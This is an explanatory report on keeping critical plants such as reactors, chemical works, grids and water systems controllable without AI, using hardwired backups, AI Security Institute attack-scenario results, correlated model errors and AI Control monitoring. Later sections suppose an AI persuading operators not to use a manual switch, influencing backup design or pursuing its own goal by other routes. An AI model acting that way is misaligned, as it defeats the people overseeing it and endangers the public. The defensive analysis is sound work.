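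A hardwired backup can withstand a cyber attack only if its whole path is free of software. Modern breakers, valve controllers and battery chargers often contain small processors that do not appear on a simplified diagram. A hardwired switch may end at one of these devices or depend on it for power. The power-off test of the AP1000's backup would reveal a hidden dependence on the protection system's power supply. A better test for a cyber attack would leave the main system running and make it send opposing commands while technicians use the backup. Technicians could run this test in a factory or on a simulator, though nobody would want to run it on a fuelled reactor.

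The crew also has to decide to use the switch. If an attacker makes every screen show a healthy plant, nobody will use the switch, so the attacker may not need to disable it. Hardwired switches therefore need hardwired displays and alarms beside them.

People on site remain a threat. In August 2014, someone drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, badly damaging the turbine. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off for more than four months. Investigators concluded that it was sabotage, but the culprit has never been publicly identified. The turbine is outside the reactor's safety systems and nobody was in danger, but the case shows that an insider can do expensive damage without touching a computer. An insider could also cut a wire, remove a fuse or leave a test bypass in place.

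A supplier could deliver relays or switches that fail under certain conditions. Tampering with a relay is harder to hide than tampering with software, because a relay has few parts and technicians can take it apart. It is also harder to do on a large scale, since a hostile change to a program reaches every copy at once. Hardwiring does not prevent sabotage, but the saboteur usually needs access to the equipment.

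### Using the backup to do harm

An attacker might want to operate the backup instead of disabling it. A needless trip would deprive the grid of power, but a needless depressurisation would be far more dangerous.

Requiring two subsystems to agree works well against accidental starts but much less well against deliberate ones. If the two subsystems use identical processors, an attacker who can make one give a false command can probably do the same to the other. If the second attempt has a 90% chance of working once the first has succeeded, the second subsystem reduces the attacker's overall chance of success by only a tenth.

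Leaving depressurisation to hardwired manual switches removes that remote route. An insider in the control room could still use them, so designers make it harder for one person to do so unnoticed. Mitsubishi separated the US-APWR's permissive switch from its backup panel because of the risk of fire, but the distance also makes hasty misuse harder. Locks and alarms on the panel also help, but each adds a little time to the crew's response in an emergency. A lock that only the shift supervisor can open would be a poor choice for a function needed within minutes.

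Attackers could also exploit how operators react to false starts. After several, a crew might bypass the backup until someone found the cause, leaving the plant without it. Clear limits on how long a backup may stay bypassed would reduce this risk.

### How much do AI models help an attacker?

To defeat two different systems, an attacker needs two kinds of expertise and a lot of patience. AI models might provide some of both. The most relevant official tests come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates new models. One of its scenarios, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

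In results published in March 2026, the best models completed an average of 1 to 1.5 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had also failed to finish. It got stuck in the part of the scenario that involved ordinary office computers, so its skill with industrial equipment was largely untested. In May the institute reported that a later version of the same model had completed the whole scenario in three of ten attempts.

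A 30% success rate is more worrying if the attacker can keep trying. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one could alert the plant. The simulation did not capture this well, because the institute's test networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The scenario was also much smaller than a power station. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

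However, test results are out of date almost as soon as the institute publishes them. Models went from completing three steps to completing the whole attack in about two months, and developers have since released more capable ones. A plant owner choosing a protection system to last 40 years should not rely on any limit these tests found.

In the formula above, better AI models would increase a, the chance of defeating the main digital system. They would also increase s for any backup that the attacker can reach through a network, since a model that has learned one platform can start on the next with little extra effort. They would have much less effect on s for a backup with no software in its path, because the attacker still needs someone at the plant or help from a supplier. AI could make it easier to deceive or recruit these people, but a test on a simulated network does not measure that.

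## Is AI used in reactor control today, and what do regulators allow?

Nuclear plants are adopting AI, mainly to search and sort documents and to spot equipment that is starting to fail. No commercial power reactor is publicly known to use a machine-learning system to move its control rods or start its emergency cooling. U.S. rules do not expressly forbid this, but an applicant would struggle to show that such a system was reliable enough.

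A machine-learning program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. An ordinary protection system acts automatically but does not learn, because engineers set its limits in advance. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), makes a similar distinction between automation, which follows predefined rules, and autonomy, in which a system responds to situations that its designers did not program. It also notes that a system can be autonomous without AI, so a developer who calls a reactor "autonomous" may not be proposing machine learning.

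### Documents, maintenance, advice and control

Office work is probably the most established use. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California was installing Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon that uses generative AI to search the plant's records. The agendas of NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list similar projects, including a document search tool at the reactor developer TerraPower (March 2025), but don't show how much staff rely on them.

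AI also helps with maintenance. In August 2021 Exelon, whose nuclear plants now belong to Constellation, presented a project to automate its corrective action programme, in which workers report problems and managers decide what to do about them. Other programs learn a pump's normal readings and alert staff when they change. This idea is fairly old, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) cites earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning, including one from 2000.

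Owners might also use such programs to meet the testing requirements for safety-related components. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined this possibility for the NRC. In May 2026, NRC staff described a graded approach to reviewing the programs. Scrutiny depends on how much the component matters to safety, whether the program describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a wrong answer would cause, and how well proven the method is. The staff were still developing a way to evaluate machine learning in these programs.

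It is less clear whether AI is used to advise operators. Argonne National Laboratory is developing a tool to detect plant faults early, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Such a tool would become an adviser if it also told the crew how to respond. The joint paper discusses an AI adviser in a control room only as a hypothetical case. There is no well-documented example at a commercial plant, but a plant could be using one without having announced it.

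Direct control by AI would be much harder to introduce without the regulator knowing, since a licensed reactor's owner would normally need its approval. In 2024 the three regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety and security as limited. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which two national laboratories prepared and evaluated a mock submission for an AI safety application. Using a mock submission suggests that the NRC had few real ones to learn from.

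### The three regulators' paper

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC classify AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how autonomously the system operates. If AI suggests a design change to a safety system, engineers can check it before using it, although a mistake they miss could be serious. If AI controls or protects a reactor, people may not have time to check its output, so the plant needs either AI that works properly or more robust equipment that can cope when it does not.

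The regulators prefer the robust equipment for the good reasons that nobody knows how to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit what the AI can command, and an independent system to deal with its failures. Where a failure would be serious enough, they think using AI at all would be very hard to justify.

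Suppose an AI program controls a motor that can add reactivity, and the motor's gearing limits it to an illustrative 0.001 dollars per second, which no software could exceed. A wrong command that lasted a minute would add only 0.06 dollars. Reaching one dollar, where a reactor's power rises too fast for ordinary control, would take almost 17 minutes, so the protection system would have time to trip the reactor. The argument for safety would rest on the gears and the protection system, which engineers know how to analyse.

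The regulators are less confident about human oversight. Operators can memorise the logic circuits of today's systems and usually notice when one misbehaves, but nobody can do that with a large neural network. If the AI is nearly always right, operators may stop checking it and so stop being an effective backup. The paper asks designers to work out how operators will know when to step in, how they will take control, and when they can hand it back.

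Even AI that has nothing to do with safety equipment can affect safety. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on the turbine, which then trips more often and causes more reactor trips. If the reactor needs a trip once a year and its protection system fails 5 times in 100,000 demands, a failed trip happens about once in 20,000 years. If the extra turbine faults double the number of reactor trips and the protection system stays the same, a failed trip happens about once in 10,000 years.

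According to its disclaimer, the paper does not represent requirements or guidance, and each regulator will make its own assessment of any proposal.

### The NRC's later work

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment by the Southwest Research Institute of whether the NRC's regulations and more than 500 guides could accommodate AI. The NRC describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient". Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found possible gaps in 71 guides, mostly where the text assumes a person will do something.

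Most of the regulations require an action to be completed without specifying that a human must do it, so an owner could argue for giving some of the operators' tasks to AI. The plant would still need manual switches, because the IEEE standards and the fourth point of NRC policy require controls that operators can use. An AI protection system would also run on digital equipment, so the NRC's policy on common-cause failures should apply to it.

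The institute left open whether AI systems should have a switch that hands control to operators, and whether operators should train only on the controls they normally operate themselves. Limiting training in this way would be a mistake for any control they might need after the AI failed, since they would have had no practice with it. For fallback, the institute wanted AI systems to detect inputs very different from their training data, identify anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

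The assessment is advisory and changes no rules. In September 2025, Dennis reported that an NRC working group preferred various kinds of guidance and ranked both new regulations and no change among its least preferred options. The group noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. Sweden's nuclear regulator published research describing a similar lack of guidance on which methods to use (SSM, 2025).

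Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so "SI-enabled plant monitoring" may mean nothing more advanced than the anomaly detectors described above.

### The guidance on operational technology

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners who want to add AI to operational technology, the digital equipment that monitors or controls physical processes in places such as power stations and water works. The advice is voluntary and does not override any existing rule.

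The guidance is blunter about safety functions than the nuclear regulators' paper. It says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to make sure they can return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to decide in advance what level of poor AI performance would make them switch back.

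A human operator helps only if there is time to intervene. CISA acknowledges that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, and recommends teaching them to check the AI's output against other sensors or even their own senses. Checking against other sensors works much like the independent displays described earlier, and has the same weakness if those sensors feed the same computer.

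### Machine-learning control in research

Most research on AI control uses simulated reactors. In a 2025 study, Leo Tunkle, Majdi Radaideh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to turn the drums that control the power of a simulated microreactor. The program tracked short changes in demand more closely than a conventional controller did and performed better with noisy measurements. The conventional controller was more accurate in 300-minute runs, but the program stayed within 1% of the target even though it had trained only on short runs.

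This is a good result for routine changes in power, but it is weak evidence about safety. The reactor was a simplified mathematical model that treats the core as a single point. A simulator makes it easy to run the 30,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But those trials would show only that the program works in situations the simulator can produce, and the simulator's designers may have left out the dangerous one.

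Some experiments have used real hardware. In 2022 Idaho National Laboratory connected a digital twin, a computer model that takes in live data, to a test rig for microreactor parts. The rig was heated electrically and contained no nuclear fuel. The twin predicted its temperatures and adjusted it automatically. In 2023 the laboratory and Idaho State University connected another twin to the university's five-watt training reactor. That twin used machine learning to predict the reactor's behaviour but did not control it. Researchers at Belgium's BR1 research reactor tested a controller based on fuzzy logic in the 1990s, but that method uses rules that people write.

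Titles in this field can be misleading. An NRC project on "autonomous control algorithms" for boiling water reactors was about using a core simulator to plan fuel loading and control-rod sequences, not about letting the algorithm run a reactor (NRC, 2021).

Developers of microreactors have a strong financial reason to want fewer operators. A reactor that produces 5 megawatts of electricity and sells it at $100 per megawatt-hour earns at most about $4.4 million a year. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes about five people, who at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, or 23% of that income. At a 1,100-megawatt plant, the same cost is about 0.1% of income.

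Westinghouse, for example, designs its eVinci microreactor to run largely by itself while staff monitor it from elsewhere. NRC staff identified remote and autonomous operation as policy questions in 2020, and the agency is still working on its rules for such reactors. A developer could achieve much of this autonomy with passive cooling and fixed logic. A simple circuit could trip the reactor if it lost its connection to the remote staff. False commands sent over a working connection would be harder to guard against, whether or not AI was involved.

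### AI that works on both the main system and its backup

AI could weaken a plant's backups without controlling the reactor. Engineers might use it to write or check the software, procedures and maintenance plans for both the protection system and its diverse backup. Both systems could then contain the same mistake, even if their electronics are different.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that existing nuclear standards already cover software tools used to develop safety systems. The questions are whether a tool can introduce or miss a fault, and whether engineers can verify its output in another way. The NRC's rule against using shared tools for two diverse technologies within one system seems to cover an AI assistant that worked on both.

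Suppose the specifications of the main system and the backup contain the same mistake, and a reviewer has a 1 in 10 chance of missing it. If two people check the specifications independently, both miss it 1 time in 100. If one AI model checks both, a blind spot for that kind of mistake would affect both checks, so both miss it 1 time in 10. A second, similar model may share the blind spot.

If many plants use maintenance plans from the same AI model, one mistake could spread to all of them. The three regulators also mention this risk for AI shared by several reactor sites. If each plan has a 1% chance of omitting a step that a breaker needs, and 50 reactors have separately written plans, an average of 0.5 reactors will have the gap, and it is practically impossible for all 50 to have it. If all 50 use a plan from the same model, the average is unchanged, but there is a 1% chance that every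 reactor has the gap. A hardwired backup is exposed to the same risk because its relays and breakers also need maintenance.

AI could also affect which changes the regulator reviews. Under the NRC's 50.59 rule, American owners can make many changes to a plant without prior NRC approval if they first show that the changes meet certain criteria. At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Nuclearn gave a talk on how AI is transforming this work. If a new connection made an old shutdown panel depend on the digital system, and both an AI assistant and the engineer who signed the form missed this, the owner could remove a backup without NRC review.

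The NRC also uses AI. The same workshop included a talk on using AI in reviewing requests to raise a reactor's power. FedScoop (2026) quotes the NRC's chief data officer as saying the agency is taking "small steps". If applicants and reviewers come to rely on similar models, the regulator's check will be less independent than it looks.

Some of these tools could also prevent accidents. At Salem, a good document search might have found the lubrication instructions that the technicians did not know about, and even a simple program could have flagged the delay that staff overlooked in the printout. A person could have checked either result in a few minutes by reading the instructions or the printout. Checking an AI-written program for a protection system would take far longer.

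## What would it take to keep a critical plant controllable without AI?

CISA advises keeping a way to return to manual control, which requires more than a switch. The nuclear industry has worked for decades on a similar problem, the failure of a protection system, and its practice suggests what an owner would need. The goal is AI-independent control, which is the ability to bring a plant to a safe state and confirm that it is there without relying on any AI system. Ordinary automation with fixed limits can remain in use.

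### Six requirements

The owner first needs to define a safe state for the plant. A reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, so the definition has to list what must keep running and specify how long the plant can stay in that state before it needs more water, fuel or people.

The manual signal has to enter downstream of any equipment that an AI system can influence. The US-APWR's emergency cooling switches connect too far upstream, at the protection system's own controllers. An AI can influence equipment without commanding it, for example by choosing a valve's alarm limits, writing its controller's program or setting its maintenance schedule. An engineer can find where to connect a switch by tracing every wire and setting back from the valve to the first thing an AI could change.

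Operators also need readings that are separate from the control system. In an interview reported by ExecutiveGov, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued for analogue instruments because they would stop an attacker from controlling both the system and "your ability to perceive your system". A faulty AI that both runs a process and summarises it for the crew creates the same problem without an attacker.

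The crew must have enough time to act, with a margin. If that isn't possible, the owner needs a simple automatic device with fixed limits, or a process that goes wrong more slowly.

Enough trained people have to be on shift. They need to practise recognising when to take over, since that skill seems to fade faster than the ability to work the controls. They also need the authority to disconnect the AI without asking a manager. If disconnecting it costs money, an operator who expects to be blamed for a false alarm will hesitate.

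Finally, the owner has to test the manual path regularly with the AI and the digital systems disconnected. Technicians do something similar at an AP1000 before fuel loading. A plant whose software changes every few weeks would need to repeat the test, because any change might create a hidden dependence. If such changes disable the backup λ times a year, and the plant tests it at intervals of τ years and repairs what it finds, the backup is unavailable for a fraction of the time

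U ≈ λτ / 2

With one bad change every five years (λ = 0.2) and a yearly test, the backup is unavailable about 10% of the time. Monthly testing reduces that to 0.8%, and testing after each change would reduce it further.

These tests are good for finding broken connections, but they provide little evidence that the backup is reliable. After ten yearly tests without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident only that the backup fails less than about 26% of the time.

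### A chemical reactor

Many chemical reactors are easier to stop than a nuclear one. In some, a pump slowly adds one ingredient to a vessel that already holds another, and a cooling jacket removes the heat released as the two react. To stop the process, the operator closes the feed valve and fully opens the cooling valve. Springs can move both valves to these positions when the power or air fails, so one switch that cuts off the power or air can move them both.

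This works only if little of the second ingredient is waiting to react. If cooling is lost as the feed stops, the temperature can reach roughly

T_max ≈ T + X × ΔT

where T is the normal temperature, X is the unreacted share of the second ingredient, and ΔT is how much the mixture would heat up if all of that ingredient reacted at once. Suppose the process runs at 80 °C, ΔT is 200 °C, and the mixture starts to decompose violently at 140 °C. The most that may safely accumulate is

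X = (140 − 80) / 200 = 30%

If an AI program feeds the vessel faster to shorten each batch and lets 50% accumulate, the temperature could reach 180 °C. The stop switch would still close the valve, but too late to prevent the temperature rise.

The owner therefore has to protect the safe state before anyone needs it. A narrow section of pipe can limit the feed to a rate the reaction can keep up with, whatever the software commands. The ingredient also accumulates if the mixture gets too cold or the stirrer stops, so a relay should shut off the feed in either case.

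Some chemical reactions can't be stopped by cutting off the feed, because all the ingredients are already in the vessel. This was the case at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007, when the cooling failed and the vessel exploded, killing four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the cooling system had no backup. In a process like this, the manual path has to start a second source of cooling, add a chemical that halts the reaction, or dump the mixture into a tank of cold liquid.

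Testing the manual controls is cheaper at a batch plant than at a nuclear plant because, between batches, technicians can fill the vessel with water, disconnect the computers and work every valve from the manual panel.

### A grid or a water supply

A power grid has no equivalent of the closed feed valve, because stopping it is the accident. Generation and demand have to match continuously. If part of the generation disappears, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

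f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost share of generation, and H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in seconds of full output. With f₀ at 50 hertz, ΔP at 5% and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz a second and would reach 49 hertz in about three seconds if nothing responded.

No crew could respond in that time, but governors on the generators can. If they are not enough, relays disconnect some customers when the frequency falls below a fixed limit. Both measure the frequency locally and need no command from a control centre. Keeping this equipment simple, local and out of the AI's reach is probably the most important part of controlling a grid without AI.

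People can take over afterwards. The safe state for them to maintain is a smaller service that they can run by hand, perhaps divided into several separate areas that each supply hospitals, water pumps and as many homes as possible.

In December 2015 a cyber attack cut off part of Ukraine's grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) says the attack affected more than 225,000 people. *In the Age of Cybercrime, the Best Insurance May Be Analog* (2016) gives an earlier figure of 80,000 customers and reports that workers restored power within hours by resetting breakers by hand. The Senate committee notes that Ukraine's grid relied on manual equipment more than most American utilities do. The case is good evidence that manual restoration can work where crews still know how to do it, but it does little to show that a more automated utility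 could do the same.

Staffing may be the limit on manual control. Suppose a blacked-out utility has 600 substations, a crew needs an hour to travel to each one and switch it, and the batteries that operate the breakers last eight hours. Sixty crews can reach 480 substations before the batteries run down. If the utility has cut its field staff to 20 crews because software does most of the switching, they can reach 160.

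A water supply falls between the two plants because it can store its product. A town that uses 10,000 cubic metres a day and keeps 5,000 in a raised tank has about 12 hours to get its pumps running by hand. The supply still cannot stop, because once the pipes lose pressure, dirty water can leak in through cracks and fire crews have no water. The chlorine pump needs its own safeguard, such as a maximum speed too low to deliver a dangerous dose.

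| Requirement | Chemical reactor with a controlled feed | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Feed closed, cooling fully on | Smaller areas that supply essential users |
| Manual path | One panel wired to a few valves | Breaker controls at every substation |
| Separate readings | A thermometer and pressure gauge with their own wires | Local meters, with reports by a radio system that the AI cannot reach |
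| Time | Usually minutes | Seconds to hold the frequency, hours to restore supply |
| People | The crew on shift | Field crews across a region |
| Test | The whole system, between batches | One area at a time |

Testing a grid in parts misses the hardest step, which is joining the parts together. In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA had utility crews restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while another team played the attackers. Exercises like this can test the whole restart sequence without risking anyone's power supply, although a small grid is much easier to restart than a national one.

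### Where the nuclear model breaks down

Nuclear operators can trip the reactor when in doubt because the rest of the grid makes up the lost power. Grid operators who disconnect customers when in doubt cause the harm they want to prevent, so their threshold for taking over from an AI has to be higher. A slow or subtle fault can therefore continue for longer before they step in.

Manual controls are also harder to guard on the grid than in a nuclear plant. A nuclear plant keeps them behind fences and armed guards, but a Department of Energy official told the Senate committee that many grid assets are in places open to the public. A hardwired switch in a roadside substation keeps out remote attackers, but a trespasser may be able to use it.

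Cost is another obstacle. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, said in the 2016 article that analogue backups across the national grid would be "prohibitively expensive". The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. A system with three employees cannot keep a trained crew on every shift or buy a simulator, but it could afford a float switch that stops a pump when the tank is full.

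The most serious difficulty arises if the owner has rebuilt the plant's operation around AI. Suppose software can safely run a set of power lines at 95% of their capacity because it adjusts the flows every few seconds, while people need to stay at 80% to have time to react. Under manual control, the lines would carry about 16% less power. Even if every switch worked, the utility would have to cut off some customers unless it had kept spare capacity. There may be no manual way to schedule a million home batteries and car chargers.

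Governments are encouraging this kind of change. The 2026 to 2030 plan from CESER, the US Department of Energy's office for energy security, describes a federal programme that aims to speed up grid modernisation with AI. Before building a modernised grid, an owner who wants a fallback would have to work out how people could run it without AI, and accept some lost efficiency.

### Danzig's proposal

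The best-known argument for using this idea outside nuclear power is Danzig's *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that the qualities that make digital systems useful, such as easy communication and flexibility, also make them insecure, and that no defence can fully protect them. His executive summary, which appears in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, proposes giving up some of the benefits in the most important systems. Owners would strip those systems down, add people and non-digital components, use diverse alternatives, and design for partial failure. The government would leave less critical systems alone.

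His thinking came from the nuclear industry, according to the 2016 article. In the same article, Perry Pederson, formerly of the NRC, claims that "You can't lie to analog equipment." That is too strong, because the relief valve lamp at Three Mile Island and the level gauge at Fukushima both misled their crews without any software. The defensible claim is that nobody can falsify an analogue reading over a network.

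The proposal is a response to the risk of accidents as well as attacks. Marx, in *Is Digital Always Better?*, connects it to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, in which parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Computers that share a network can make each other fail even if the network has no outside connection.

Danzig's paper presents an argument without data. It reports no trial of an analogue backup, so its influence is easier to see in legislation than in equipment.

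### The American pilot on non-digital controls

Senators Angus King, Jim Risch and others first introduced what became the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, six months after the attack on Ukraine's power grid. King's office described a "retro" approach that would replace key computer-connected devices with analogue and human-operated ones. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as Section 5726 of the annual defence act.

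The law gave the Department of Energy 180 days to set up a two-year pilot study at its national laboratories, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The laboratories would work with volunteer companies to find new kinds of weakness and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built controls and physical controls. A working group that included the NRC would develop a national engineering strategy. Congress authorised $11.5 million in all, but it set up no replacement programme and created no power to issue regulations.

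The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists what came out of this work:

- A National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy.
- A searchable collection of more than 75 security standards for industrial control systems.
- A reference architecture for electricity companies, with versions for substations, power stations, small local generators and control centres.
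- Twenty categories of weakness in industrial control systems, including some that come from design and human factors.

None of these is an evaluation of analogue controls, though they may all be useful. The law required a final report to Congress within two years of the first spending, with an analysis of each method's feasibility. In December 2025 the department's page still listed its final report as "coming soon". Congress may have received it privately, and information that companies share under the pilot is legally exempt from disclosure. The public therefore has no results from the one federal programme meant to show whether non-digital controls are practical.

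### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, the strategy on that list, has outlasted the pilot. Engineers using this approach, which Idaho National Laboratory developed, assume that someone will misuse the digital controls and design the physical plant to limit the damage. For example, a water company might have a pump that can reach 12 bar, feeding pipes that burst at 10 bar. An intruder might change a software limit on the pump, so the company could instead fit a mechanical relief valve or buy a pump that cannot exceed 9 bar.

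This method suits AI well because the engineer does not have to predict why a command will be wrong. The smaller pump protects the pipes whether the bad command comes from an attacker, a programming mistake or an AI that has learned the wrong behavior. It does not protect against the opposite failure, in which the pump stops and the town runs out of water.

The 2022 strategy has five pillars, which ExecutiveGov lists as awareness, education, development, current infrastructure and future infrastructure. In 2023 the laboratory published an implementation guide based on 12 principles, including engineered controls, simpler designs and planned resilience. The approach is voluntary and has so far produced mainly guidance and training. The strategy document cannot show how many plants have changed their designs or how much safer they are.

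In 2015, DARPA started a $36 million programme to detect malicious software from the heat, sound and radio signals that computers give off, according to the 2016 article. Such detection gives an owner a way to check the computer independently, much as a hardwired gauge does for the plant.

### Could a second AI be the backup?

A second AI would be cheaper than a trained crew and could take over tasks too complex for people, such as scheduling those million batteries. Its value as a diverse backup depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the first.

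The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

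The 60% figure is easy to misread. It does not mean that the second model fails in 60% of the cases where the first one does. A plant that compares two AIs will miss an error with probability

P(missed) = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors are independent and random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. They would give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so comparing their answers would miss errors on 1.3% of questions. If the second model also gets wrong half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 10%. If they agree on 60% of those, the comparison misses errors on 6% of questions, more than four times as many.

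Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' errors became more similar as the models improved, using a measure that discounts the agreement two accurate models would show anyway. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, which is a weakness when they are used to supervise other models.

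These studies provide limited evidence about industrial plants. They mostly used multiple-choice questions, in which a plausible wrong option can mislead every model. Errors in the tests may also exaggerate the correlation. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in one widely used test contain errors, such as a wrong official answer. If two models both give the true answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, they are counted as making the same mistake. This affects the best models most, because they make few other errors. Developers have also replaced the models in these studies with newer ones, and a plant controller trained on sensor readings might behave differently from a language model.

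Even so, the studies put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that two AIs are independent. They support the older finding that separately written programs fail together on hard inputs. They measure only unintentional mistakes, so they don't show what would happen if one model tried to deceive or cooperate with the other. Two AIs in a plant would probably also share sensors, computers, networks and power.

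A second AI could be useful as a monitor. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a trusted, weaker model check code from an untrusted, stronger one, with limited human review. A chemical plant could let a second AI raise alarms and request a shutdown, but never block one. If it missed something, the relays and the crew could still shut the plant down. No single action is always safe for a power grid, so a second AI there could warn people but should not override anything.

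### Could a capable AI get around the backup?

A manual switch does not help if an AI system can talk the operator out of using it. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested a related skill in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took an online quiz while chatting with either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with the model and 35% with the person.

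Licensed operators with instruments in front of them should be harder to fool than quiz takers, who had little at stake. But the tested model is old, and a crew might have come to trust its plant's AI after years of good advice. The AI could also mislead operators without intending to, because a confident but mistaken explanation can be as convincing as a deceptive one.

The owner can set the conditions for taking over from the AI in advance, such as a separate thermometer reading above 95 °C for two minutes, and require the crew to act on them without consulting the AI. This would probably work better than relying on operators to argue more effectively, because it removes most of the AI's opportunity to persuade them during an emergency. It does not help if the AI has already spent a year persuading managers to raise the limit, so people who rely on other sources of information need to review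 any changes to the conditions.

AI might also influence the backup's design, as the previous section describes. An engineer can check the whole design of a small hardwired backup on paper and with a meter, and the disconnection test shows whether the backup works on that day. Neither check would reliably find a part that fails only under rare conditions, which is a reason to buy common parts from ordinary suppliers and to have people choose the test cases.

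The third objection is that an AI could cause harm without touching the plant, in ways that no control-room switch would affect. It could help someone attack a different target, disrupt the supply of fuel or chemicals, or mislead the public about whether the water is safe.

The usual reply is that a backup need only limit one route to harm. A fire door is worth having even though it does not stop floods. The reply is right as far as it goes, but its value depends on what happens once that route is closed. If wrong commands to plants make up a share s of the total risk, and the backup blocks a fraction c of that share, the total risk falls by

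s × c × (1 − d)

where d is the fraction of the blocked harm that reappears by another route. With s at 20% and c at 90%, the risk falls by 18% if nothing moves elsewhere and by 9% if half of it does.

For mistakes, d is close to zero. An AI that misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve does not look for another way to cause damage when a relay closes it. The reply therefore holds well for accidents, which may be the most common problem. But d could be large if the harm is deliberate, whether it comes from a person using AI or an AI pursuing its own goal. In slides for a talk on his paper, Danzig (2015) warns of this "displacement" in ordinary crime, which moves to wherever resistance is lowest.

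Owners and governments could test how well a manual backup protects against attack by giving a team of attackers a goal, such as cutting off a town's water for a day, and letting them use any route. The team would first attack a utility with no manual backup, then one that has it. If they succeed equally often, the backup has only changed their method. It might still be worth having if the remaining routes are slower or do damage that is easier to repair.

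Owners can also cancel the safety benefit of a backup by relying more on the AI. If a backup halves the chance that a wrong command does harm, but the owner then gives the AI twice as many opportunities to issue one, the plant is no safer.
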